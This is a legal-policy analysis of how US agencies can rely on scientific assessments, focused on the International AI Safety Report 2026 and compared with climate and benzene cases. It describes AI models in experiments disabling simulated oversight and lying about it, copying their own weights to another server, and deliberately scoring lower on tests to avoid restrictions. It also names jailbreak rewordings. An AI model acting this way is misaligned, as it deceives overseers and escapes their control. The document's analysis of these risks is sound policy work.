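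The ruling offers agencies little reassurance. Williams noted that if the report influenced a rule, the companies could use their comments to challenge its science and allege bias, and a court could then review the rule as usual. The ruling therefore only postponed the dispute until the stage at which losing would do the FDA the most harm. The FDA could probably have avoided the dispute by openly waiving the conflicts, as the law allows in some cases. The companies' lawyer admitted that he might have had no claim if it had done so.

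Leon's reasoning would be hard to apply to every panel. Many of the people who know most about nicotine have worked for drug companies or testified in court, so a strict rule would leave an agency with less expertise. But the FDA had denied that any conflict existed, when admitting it and explaining why the agency needed these members would have been much easier to defend.

### Five scientists and the proposed repeal

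In July 2025 the Energy Department published a report arguing that others had overstated the dangers of climate change. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had personally chosen the five scientists who wrote it, called the Climate Working Group. On 1 August EPA formally proposed to rescind the endangerment finding, relying heavily on a draft of the report for its scientific claims.

Other scientists responded within weeks. According to Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision*, Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University led 85 climate scientists in a review that called the report "not scientifically credible". A group of 114 public health researchers also sent EPA a rebuttal as a comment. Dessler complained that the group behind the report had no proper peer review and ignored research that contradicted it.

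Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, gave an example. The group had correctly cited her finding that some crops grow faster with more carbon dioxide in the air, but it left out her finding that the crops also become less nutritious. When the concentration doubled, the protein in wheat and rice fell by about 10% and the B vitamins by about 30%. Evidence of an omission like this is more useful to a court than a general charge of bad science because a reader can check it against the original study.

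The National Academies published their own review in September 2025, concluding that EPA's 2009 finding "was accurate, has stood the test of time" and was now supported by even stronger evidence. Kolman, Donahue and colleagues (2025) used this review in *Reconsideration of 2009 Endangerment Finding and Greenhouse Gas Vehicle Standards*, their comments to EPA on behalf of six environmental groups, to argue that EPA had unlawfully disregarded decades of the Academies' work. Section 307(d) of the Clean Air Act lends that argument some support because it requires EPA to explain departures from the Academies' work.

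Kolman and colleagues also argued that the Energy Department and EPA had violated FACA. The groups said that the department had set up the working group in secret, chosen members from one side of the debate, and ignored its duties to open meetings and disclose records. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law when it formed the working group.

The environmental groups could sue before EPA issued its final rule because the Supreme Court held in 1989 that people can sue under FACA when an agency denies them access to a committee's records or meetings. The Court treated the denial itself as an injury. The menthol case was different because the tobacco companies' main complaint was about a future regulation that might never come.

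EPA issued the final repeal in February 2026, a few weeks after the ruling. In a footnote, it said it "is not relying" on the working group's report "for any aspect of this final action" because of some commenters' concerns. Dessler thought EPA had dropped the report because it "couldn't defend it in court". EPA has not said so, but his explanation is plausible. To use the report, EPA would have had to answer detailed rebuttals from two large groups of scientists and the Academies, and a court had just found the panel that wrote it unlawful.

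An agency may side with a minority of experts if it explains why, so the working group's small size and unpopular conclusions did not in themselves rule out relying on it. The department's bigger problem was that it had skipped nearly all the steps the IPCC and the Academies use to show that they have treated the evidence fairly.

### What the final repeal rests on

Without the working group, EPA relied mainly on law. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) identifies three grounds. EPA argued that:

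- greenhouse gases from new vehicles do not contribute to "air pollution" as section 202(a) uses the term;
- Congress has not spoken clearly enough to give EPA authority over these emissions, as recent Supreme Court decisions require;
- even if EPA had the authority, the standards would be futile.

EPA's first argument, which it had explained in its proposal, was that "air pollution" means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. The second argument comes from the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance. The Harvard program criticises EPA for combining the three grounds in a way that blurs the separate steps of the analysis.

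EPA's first two grounds did not require it to refute the IPCC or the Academies. It wrote that, under its reading of the law, it "cannot resolve remaining scientific controversies" in this rule. Critics noticed how little science it published. Inside Climate News reports that EPA's analysis of the repeal's effects was 35 pages long, compared with 884 for its 2024 vehicle emission standards. Page counts are a crude measure. An agency that says it has no authority also needs less science than one setting a limit, but EPA can use that defence only if its reading of the law is right.

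After *Loper Bright*, EPA gets no deference on that question. It must also overcome *Massachusetts v. EPA*, which held that section 202(a)(1) authorises it to regulate greenhouse gases. The D.C. Circuit cannot overrule that decision, so it could uphold EPA's main argument only if it found that the 2007 ruling, or later Supreme Court decisions, allowed that argument. Kolman and colleagues say that the 2007 ruling does not allow it.

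The futility argument is different because it depends on facts. EPA needs evidence of how much the vehicle standards would affect the climate, and its opponents say the agency changed this evidence after the public had commented.

### The dispute over EPA's new modelling

The American Public Health Association and other health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit (No. 26-1037). Clearinghouse's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* gives the filing date as 18 February 2026, the day the repeal appeared in the *Federal Register*. The challengers include the American Lung Association and the Sierra Club, according to PBS's *Groups sue Trump's EPA over repeal of rule that supported climate protections*. States and cities have also sued.

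In April some of the challengers asked the court not to schedule written arguments until EPA had answered four petitions. The petitions asked EPA to reconsider the repeal and take comments on the modelling and other material behind its futility argument (Climate Litigation Database). In June a coalition including some of the same groups gave EPA formal notice that it would sue over the unanswered petitions (Chemnick 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). The notice gave EPA 180 days to respond, until around 9 December 2026.

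On 29 July a large group of challengers, including about 20 states, asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the case for 30 days. Their main argument was that EPA had used the Climate Working Group's draft to support its futility argument in the proposal, then replaced the draft in the final rule with a new analysis built on "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs". Menton (2026) quotes this argument in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, a blog post attacking the motion.

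The challengers had a procedural reason to ask for a delay. Under the Clean Air Act, parties can generally raise in court only the objections they made during the comment period. If they could not have objected then, they must first ask EPA to reconsider. EPA had not yet published the modelling during the comment period, so the challengers had to ask for reconsideration before they could object to it in court.

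According to the Climate Litigation Database, on 5 October 2026 the court denied the request to suspend the case. It also denied a request by a group of young people to block the repeal while the case continued, finding that they had not met the "stringent" requirements for such an order. It left the judges who will hear the main arguments to decide a motion to add material to the rulemaking record, and it told the parties to propose a format for their briefs. None of these orders decided whether the repeal is lawful.

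The modelling may not matter. If the judges accept either of EPA's arguments about its authority, they can uphold the repeal without looking at the science. If they reject both, EPA will have only its futility argument, which faces two problems. The D.C. Circuit has a long-standing rule against keeping critical data from commenters, and the argument depends on how much good regulation would do, which the court excluded from the endangerment decision in 2012.

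EPA removed a discredited report from its record but still had to replace the report's analysis. An agency in that position could publish the new analysis and take comments on it before issuing the rule. This delays the rule by some months but removes one objection that opponents could raise.

### The 2025 science order and the IPCC withdrawal

In May 2025 President Donald Trump also changed the government's general rules on science with an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. Under the order, agencies should use science that is, among other things, reproducible, transparent about error and uncertainty, open to falsification, free of conflicts of interest and subject to unbiased peer review. They must generally publish the data and models behind influential scientific information. They must also weigh all the relevant evidence, and should avoid relying on highly unlikely, overly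 cautious scenarios unless these are legally required or otherwise relevant.

An agency that cites a synthesis may find the order's disclosure rule awkward, because it may have to find raw data that the panel never held or explain why it can't. It should also check whether the panel's conclusion depends on an extreme scenario. The order does not forbid agencies from using assessments, and an IPCC or Academies report would meet several of its requirements better than most single studies. The Climate Working Group would have had difficulty meeting the peer review requirement. If the challengers are right about the futility modelling, EPA did not follow the order's rule on publishing models.

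Private parties probably cannot enforce the order directly, because the president stated in it that it creates no legal rights. Leon discussed an earlier D.C. Circuit decision that similar wording in another executive order prevented private parties from suing an agency for ignoring that order. The order also cannot change what a statute requires, so if Congress tells an agency to act on the "best available" evidence, the agency must still do so. However, a challenger could cite the order's principles to argue that the agency handled the evidence irrationally.

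In January 2026 Trump directed the government to withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. The United States also declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Neither decision affects whether a report's findings are correct. An agency may still cite the IPCC as evidence, and the D.C. Circuit did not rely on U.S. membership in the IPCC when it upheld EPA's 2009 endangerment finding.

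The withdrawal weakens one answer to the complaint about accountability, which was that Americans could comment on IPCC drafts through their own government. It also leaves the government without a vote on future summaries. Observer organisations can still nominate American scientists as authors, but a company that objects to a finding may be unable to involve the US government until an agency proposes a rule. The agency would then need to take the company's comments especially seriously.

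### What an agency must explain when it drops an assessment

An administration that distrusts a panel cannot simply stop citing it. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court held that an agency must justify repealing a rule under the same test that applies to issuing one. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Court said that an agency changing its position must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must give a more detailed explanation if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

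If EPA had kept the Climate Working Group's report and announced that greenhouse gases do not endanger anyone, it would have had to explain why it no longer believed the IPCC, the Research Council and its own 2009 replies to comments. It would also have had to address the evidence published since then. Citing a new panel would not have been enough. The Energy Department's five scientists could have supplied some of the reasons, but EPA would have had to test those reasons against the rebuttals.

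EPA avoided most of that work by relying on its reading of the law, because an agency that decides it never had the power to act does not need to show that the scientists were wrong. It still has to acknowledge the change, and Kolman and colleagues argue that EPA must also consider how carmakers, states and trading partners have relied on the finding for 16 years. Opponents questioned in their comments whether EPA did so adequately.

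These cases suggest that an agency that based an AI safety rule on the International AI Safety Report would have similar protection. A later administration that disputed the Report's findings would have to explain why the evidence no longer supported them. The government's refusal to back the Report would not be a sufficient reason, because it has no bearing on that evidence. But the administration could also argue that the statute never covered AI models, and then the quality of the Report would hardly matter. A clear grant of authority from Congress would protect the rule against that argument better than more scientific evidence would.

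## How is the International AI Safety Report made, and what does it conclude?

The Report began at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed there to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, limited the report to summarising existing research and ruled out policy or regulatory recommendations. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal to lead the work and promised to supply the secretariat.

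An interim version of the report came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026, using evidence that had appeared before December 2025. They restricted it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2025 edition had covered. The second edition therefore contains little that an agency concerned with biased hiring software could cite, but it has detailed sections on cyberattacks and weapons.

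### Who controls the text

As chair, Bengio has more control over the Report than any one person has over an IPCC assessment. Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appoints the writers and senior advisers, sets the scope and decides the final wording. The UK published these rules for the first edition and planned to review them before later ones. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for 2026, in which the chair had "ultimate responsibility" and the writing team, under his leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content.

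More than 30 people wrote the Report. Outside specialists read early drafts, and the team then sent a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The panel's members, who are nominated by governments and international organisations, gave "technical feedback only". The senior advisers hold very different views. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who has argued that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did.

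Eighteen companies reviewed the draft, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A frontier AI rule would affect these five more than almost anyone, and they would struggle to argue later that they had no chance to correct the Report. A consumer group might worry that the companies had persuaded the writers to soften it, and could not easily check, because the procedures do not provide for publishing the comments or the writers' replies.

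An agency should also be careful when it describes how many countries and experts were involved in the Report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is easy to misread as more than 30 countries. The exact count it gives is 29 nations plus the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Over 100 experts contributed, but most of them advised or reviewed. An opponent could easily refute a preamble claiming that 100 experts from 30 countries had reached a conclusion.

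The UK government has a larger role than any other government. It commissioned the Report, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, as PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff listed in the 2026 edition work for the institute, and the other five for Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Under the 2024 procedures, the secretariat collects the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises the chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. The chair can overrule the secretariat, but British officials are closer to the drafting than US officials are allowed to be when an Academies committee works under an agreement with a federal agency.

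Bengio and colleagues also included a disclaimer. The Report "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair", of any particular writer or adviser, or of the governments that supported it. Much of this is normal for a document with so many contributors, since each of them probably disagrees with something in it. But the disclaimer means that an agency cannot attribute a sentence in the Report to Bengio personally, or to the UK or China. It can attribute the sentence only to the Report as a synthesis of research. The writers do claim more agreement on the main points. In their conclusion they say that contributors differ on how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate, but that on core findings "there is a high degree of convergence". They list three such findings:

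- general-purpose AI is improving faster than many experts anticipated;
- the evidence for several risks has grown substantially;
- current techniques for managing the risks are improving but insufficient.

These points are too general to justify a particular requirement. An agency would have to rely on the chapters for that, and not every contributor has endorsed every sentence in them.

### Why the United States is missing

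The United States helped launch the Report at Bletchley, and the 2025 edition named its Commerce Department, but the country declined to back the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed this when the Report came out. He said American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. The department did not explain the decision, so it is unclear whether the administration objected to the content or was withdrawing from international agreements and bodies, as it did with the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. The list of nominating countries no longer includes the United States, though it now includes New Zealand, which was not represented at Bletchley.

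The refusal changed the science less than it might seem to, because even the governments that back the Report do not approve its text. The United States gave up only a seat on an advisory panel. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard, MIT, Princeton and other American universities still helped write the Report, and the largest American AI companies reviewed it. But the refusal deprives an agency of one useful argument, that its own government took part in the process and accepted the result.

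### How the process compares with older panels

When the UK government announced the guiding principles in 2024, it said they were inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. The table compares the main features. The entries for the Report combine the 2024 procedures with the text of the 2026 edition.

| | IPCC | National Academies | IARC | The Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the authors? | Officers of the working group, from nominees of governments and others | The Academies, after public comment on provisional members | IARC | The chair |
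| Who approves the text? | Governments, line by line for the summary; they only "accept" the chapters | The committee, once outside arbiters are satisfied with its response to reviewers | The Working Group, in full session | The chair has the final decision |
| Is dissent recorded? | Yes, in the text or on request | Yes, a member may add a statement | Yes, it can summarise significant differences of interpretation | Yes, panel members may have a footnote or appendix |
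| Are likelihood terms calibrated? | Yes | No standard scale | No, but it has fixed categories for the strength of evidence | No, "likely" and "very likely" appear without stated probabilities |
| Are review comments published? | Yes, with responses | No | No | No provision for it |
| Are company-written sources marked? | No standard mark | No standard mark | No standard mark | Yes, with an asterisk |

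If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides, and members who still object may have their views noted. The page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) still described that option in July 2025. The procedures do not give writers the same option. Their disagreements mostly appear in the text as "some experts" and "others", so readers can see that a dispute exists but not how many people are on each side.

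The Report gives numbers in a few places. It cites a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, while "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%. An agency could use such figures to show how wide the disagreement is, but the Report states most of its findings only in words.

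In the Report's section on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues judge that AI systems are "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, and "likely" to have contributed to online influence operations. They don't say what probability "very likely" stands for, whereas the IPCC defines it as 90%. But they give their reasons beside each judgement. For phishing, the reasons are that AI is clearly capable of the task and that several sources report criminals using it. A court could assess those reasons without a probability, but a reader could not compare the judgement with a "very likely" elsewhere in the Report.

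The report improves on the older panels by putting an asterisk next to any source that a for-profit AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. Readers need this because companies have much of the best evidence about their own models. In the table of judgements on phishing and influence operations, 11 of the 14 sources have asterisks. An asterisk does not mean that a source is wrong, and companies that detect attacks are often the only ones who can describe them. But some of these companies sell security products, and others may want to show that they catch people who misuse their models.

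The 2024 procedures call for openness about contributors' interests but, unlike IARC's rules, do not bar people with conflicts of interest from writing. The Report lists each contributor's institution. The procedures also allow high-quality sources that are not peer-reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for journals.

### Cyberattacks

Bengio and colleagues say that their evidence is uneven. They consider it robust for cybersecurity and for harms from AI-generated media, such as fraud and non-consensual sexual images. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they rely on modelling, laboratory experiments and theory.

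The International AI Safety Report found "strong evidence" that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI in cyberattacks. Underground markets sell ready-made AI hacking tools to people with little skill. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people involved only in critical decisions. As of the Report's cutoff, nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out entirely without human help.

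The best-known number in this section, 77%, comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to the detailed account, the organisers put vulnerabilities into real software, and one AI system found 77% of them, along with some other flaws that were there by accident. The executive summary describes this as finding "77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software", which suggests that the agent found about three-quarters of all the flaws in ordinary programs. Nobody could measure that, because nobody knows how many flaws a program has. The section's opening summary adds that the result placed the agent in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams, but the detailed account does not mention that ranking.

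The 77% is still impressive and supports a claim that AI systems could find many software flaws by themselves in 2025. But an agency should cite the detailed account. The D.C. Circuit excused two errors in the IPCC's work because EPA had not relied on them, and an agency that copied the summary's wording could not make that defense.

Other results were less consistent. One AI system placed in the top 3% in a hacking contest for high-school students but solved none of the challenges in a professional one. AI systems also lost track of what they were doing during long attacks and failed to recover from simple errors.

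The evidence is weakest on how much extra harm AI has caused, which is probably what a regulator would care about most. Cyberattacks have increased, but Bengio and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from AI rather than better detection or other causes. They were also unsure whether attackers or defenders would benefit more, since the same tools can find software flaws for criminals and for the software's owners. The Report therefore strongly supports a finding that people misuse AI in cyberattacks, but only weakly supports any estimate of the extra harm.

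### Biological weapons

The report's central finding on biological weapons is that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models might help novices develop such weapons. OpenAI called its decision a "precautionary approach" and said it lacked "definitive evidence" that its model was that dangerous. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 for much the same reason. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model triggered an early warning under the company's safety policy.

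These decisions were based on tests of models' knowledge and of the practical help they can give. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. This suggests that a model can supply some of the know-how that people usually gain only by working in a laboratory. It does not show that a beginner with the model could make a weapon, since the beginner would still need equipment and regulated materials, and would have to carry out difficult procedures by hand.

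Researchers test that question more directly with "uplift studies", which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect, and the differences were generally not statistically significant. A more recent study found that models without safeguards helped substantially on tasks that stand in for steps in acquiring a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues took that result from Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4, and they marked the citation with an asterisk because it comes from an AI company. They warned that the earlier studies had few participants, who may have been unrepresentative, and had become outdated as models improved. They also called for larger studies to confirm the newer results.

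Better evidence may come slowly because realistic experiments could break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons. Researchers therefore substitute harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and sometimes withhold the results. This makes the evidence weaker than the evidence on cyberattacks, where researchers can study real incidents. But the lack of direct proof is also less reassuring than it would be if scientists could run the decisive experiment.

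Specialised biological tools add to the concern. One study rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and found that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. A rule limited to general-purpose chatbots would miss many of these tools.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues report that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention, given that the result could be as severe as human extinction. They disagree about how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it.

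The International AI Safety Report identifies three conditions for a loss-of-control scenario. An AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position that allowed it to do so. The report concludes that the systems of late 2025 did not meet the first condition. They showed "early signs" of the relevant abilities but could not work reliably by themselves for long periods or keep running if people tried to shut them down.

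The early signs came mostly from experiments. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and made false statements when questioned about it. In another laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to a new server. Researchers had set up these situations to see whether such behaviour was possible, so the results give little indication of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

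The conclusion that AI systems lacked the necessary abilities is reassuring but has two weaknesses. First, abilities were growing quickly. The length of software tasks that AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Second, the conclusion depends partly on tests, which Bengio and colleagues found were becoming less reliable. Models increasingly recognised when they were being tested, and in some experiments they scored lower after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until a model is in use.

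For an agency, the most awkward gap is the lack of a clear threshold for regulation. The International AI Safety Report says it is still difficult to assess when a model would be likely enough to undermine control to justify mandatory safeguards. An agency can therefore use the Report to support requiring testing or monitoring for these abilities, but not to justify a particular threshold at which a developer must stop.

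### Safeguards

A safety rule also needs evidence that its requirements would help, and the Report is less useful on this than on the dangers. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, the thresholds they use and what the companies promise to do when a model crosses one. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence of how well they work in practice.

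Technical protections have improved but still fail. Users can sometimes get a harmful answer by rewording a request, for example by putting it in the past tense, or by splitting it into smaller steps. Removing dangerous material from the training data has shown promise for keeping a model from learning about biological threats. Once developers have released a model's weights to the public, they cannot recall it, and other people can more easily strip out its protections. The International AI Safety Report describes using several safeguards together so that one can catch what another misses, but says that no combination is perfectly reliable.

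They also raise a problem with a common way of deciding which models to regulate, which is to set a threshold for the computing power used in training. Developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers questions, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than its training suggests.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks takes time to collect and is hard to assess. Acting too early may lock in measures that do not work or even cause harm, but people may suffer serious harm while governments wait for conclusive evidence.

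The writers name four gaps that recur throughout the Report:

- developers often cannot predict what abilities a new model will have or how it will behave;
- test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in real life;
- for most risks, there is little systematic data on how often harm occurs or how severe it is;
- nobody knows whether current safeguards will work on more capable models.

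The International AI Safety Report calls the second the "evaluation gap" and gives an example. Researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more sympathetic. The models then became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. A regulator that looked only at those scores would have missed the change.

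More research would narrow some of these gaps, but others exist because companies keep information to themselves. Developers often do not publish what data they trained a model on, what safety problems they met or how it performed in internal tests. They sometimes have legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or security. Leading companies also have internal models that are more capable than the ones outsiders can study. The most expensive models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so independent scientists cannot simply build their own to check a company's claims.

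The uncertainty about the future is even wider. The Report includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from AI progress stalling to AI systems that match or surpass people at cognitive tasks. It treats all four as plausible and does not choose between them. It also does not say whether acting too early or too late would be the worse mistake. The answer depends on how much cost and danger a society is willing to accept, and the governments at Bletchley had told the Report's writers to leave such questions to policymakers.

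## Do hedged conclusions and disagreement among authors rule the Report out?

Neither hedging nor disagreement by itself stops an agency from relying on the Report. The D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's endangerment finding even though some of the evidence was significantly uncertain, and courts often let agencies choose between experts who disagree. But whether doubt defeats a rule depends on the kind of doubt and on the statute. Applying these principles to AI means extrapolating from cases about lead, benzene and nuclear waste.

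### Four kinds of doubt

Critics who call the Report uncertain could mean that its evidence is thin, that it gives a range of outcomes, that experts disagree about probabilities, or that its contributors do not endorse the whole text. These objections have different legal effects.

| Doubt | Example in the Report | Likely effect in court |
|---|---|---|
| Thin evidence | Little systematic data on how often most harms occur | Serious if the statute requires a finding that the data cannot support |
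| A range of outcomes | Four scenarios for AI progress by 2030 | Serious if part of the range falls below the legal threshold |
| Disagreement about probability | Expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly" | Manageable if the agency explains whom it believes and why, but harder if the statute requires a certain level of risk |
| No endorsement of the whole text | The disclaimer covering the chair, writers, advisers and governments | Small, unless the agency claims that everyone agreed |

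Thin evidence is a bigger problem than hedging or disagreement. An agency needs support for every finding that its statute requires, and even unanimous expert opinion cannot make up for missing measurements.

An agency can rely on a wide range of estimates if every value in it supports the agency's finding. In 2007 the IPCC estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely warm the planet by 2 to 4.5°C. Every value in that range meant substantial warming, so EPA could find danger without choosing one. The Report's scenarios are harder to use because in the slowest one AI progress stalls. If an agency is worried about dangers that only much more capable systems would pose, it has to explain why it takes the faster scenarios seriously.

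When experts disagree about a probability, the agency can adopt one side's view. EPA's advisers split over the soot limit, and the D.C. Circuit accepted the agency's choice because EPA had explained it. The disclaimer matters least, since judges review the agency's reasons and evidence rather than how many experts endorsed a report.

### Two tests for acting under uncertainty

In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's limits on lead in petrol under a statute covering fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. The court held that EPA could assess a risk and act before the harm occurred, without step-by-step proof of cause and effect, because the statute was precautionary and the evidence was at the frontier of science.

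The Supreme Court applied a stricter test in the 1980 benzene case. In 1978 OSHA had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies had linked high exposures to leukaemia. One study of Turkish shoemakers who breathed 150 to 650 parts per million found 13 cases per 100,000 workers, where doctors would have expected six. But OSHA had very little evidence about what happened at 10 parts per million. It relied instead on a general policy for carcinogens, which presumed no exposure was safe without clear proof otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage.

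The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Four justices agreed that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, so OSHA had to find that workers faced a significant risk before it could act. A fifth, William Rehnquist, voted against the rule because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic choice to the agency.

Justice John Paul Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. If the odds are one in a billion that a drink of chlorinated water will cause a fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene will kill someone, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant. Stevens left OSHA to decide, at least initially, where in that millionfold range significance begins. OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but it did not have to calculate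 an exact probability.

Stevens also wrote that OSHA may make cautious assumptions when it interprets data on carcinogens, even if it errs towards too much protection, as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supports them. He didn't require most scientists to share those assumptions.

Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, but lower courts have followed it. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Tyson* summarises a 1986 case about ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment. OSHA had estimated the danger to workers with a mathematical model based on an animal study, assuming that no level of exposure was harmless. The D.C. Circuit accepted both the animal data and the assumption.

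In that case, OSHA had numbers from an experiment and needed the assumption only to apply them to people. In the benzene case, it had used a similar assumption in place of a finding about the risk at 10 parts per million. Scientists largely agreed by then that benzene could cause leukaemia, but the rule still failed because their agreement did not cover what the statute required OSHA to find.

### Cyberattacks under each test

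Suppose Congress copied the wording of section 202(a)(1) and let an agency regulate AI models that, in its judgment, contribute to cyberattacks that may reasonably be anticipated to endanger the public.

The agency could easily show that cyberattacks are dangerous. To show that AI contributes to them, it could cite the Report's "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored groups already use AI. It would then have to judge whether that contribution is enough to endanger the public. Under *Ethyl*, it could make that judgment without waiting for proof that AI had caused a particular number of attacks, and a court would probably uphold the finding.

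A challenger's best reply would be that AI also helps defenders. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit told EPA to leave the benefits of burning fossil fuels out of its decision on endangerment, and an agency regulating AI could argue that it should likewise ignore the benefits of AI. But the comparison is imperfect, because defensive AI may reduce the harm the agency is worried about, whereas the benefits of driving don't reduce warming. Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more, so the agency would need to address that question.

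Under a statute like the one in the benzene case, the agency would also have to show that the added risk is significant and that its rule would reduce it. The Report doesn't give the size of the added risk. Suppose 2% of hospitals suffer a serious cyberattack each year. If the figure would be 1.9% without AI, AI adds one attack per thousand hospitals a year. If it would be 1%, AI adds ten. The agency couldn't tell from the evidence in the Report which case is the real one, so it would have to make its own estimate from data on incidents. It would then have to explain why the harm is serious enough to count, because Stevens's example concerned deaths, not computer failures.

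The allowance for reputable scientific thought would help the agency once it had such data. If careful analysts put the number between one and ten, the agency could probably use a figure near the top of that range.

The agency would still have to show that its rule works. Attackers who lose access to one company's models may switch to models whose weights are public. Bengio and colleagues point out that people can run these models where nobody monitors their use. A rule that covered only commercial chatbots might therefore reduce the risk very little.

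### Loss of control under each test

The Report's three conditions for a loss of control (ability, tendency and opportunity) all have to hold, so the overall probability is the product of three others:

P(loss of control) = P(ability) × P(tendency, given ability) × P(opportunity, given both)

Bengio and colleagues found that the systems of late 2025 lacked the ability, so the first factor and the product were both close to zero for those systems. An agency would therefore have to base its finding on the models that companies are likely to build while the rule is in force, and it would need newer evidence than the Report contains.

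A precautionary statute would in principle allow an agency to rely on hedged and disputed findings. Courts have accepted forecasts of sea ice decades ahead, and the D.C. Circuit has said that a small chance of a very great harm can amount to danger. But the sea ice forecasts came from physical models that scientists could test against past observations. The Report offers a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, some laboratory experiments and a wide spread of expert opinion. Severity alone can't make up for weaker evidence, because an agency could then regulate against any imaginable catastrophe.

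The amount of evidence the agency needs probably depends on what it orders companies to do. The Report gives a reasonable basis for requiring developers to test for the relevant abilities and report the results, because it documents early signs of those abilities and weaknesses in current tests. It gives a much weaker basis for banning the training of larger models. An agency that preferred to do nothing could argue that the uncertainty is too profound for any reasoned judgment, but it would have to explain why the uncertainty prevents a judgment even about a testing requirement.

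The benzene test would be much harder to pass. In the worst case, a loss of control could kill everyone, so the chance of that event is also each person's chance of dying in it. A probability of one in a thousand would match Stevens's example of a risk that a reasonable person might call significant. The agency would have to show only that the risk was more likely than not significant, even if the catastrophe itself was unlikely. But the Report contains no estimate of that probability. Researchers can check an estimate for benzene against the number of workers who fall ill, but they have no comparable way to check one for an event that has never happened.

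Hinton and Stuart Russell, another senior adviser who has warned about loss of control, represent a body of reputable scientific thought. Their views could support a cautious assumption, for example that a model which disables a simulated oversight system might do something similar in real use. OSHA made a comparable assumption when it applied animal results to people, but it could extrapolate from the numbers in the ethylene oxide study, and the AI experiments would not give an agency regulating AI a rate to extrapolate from.

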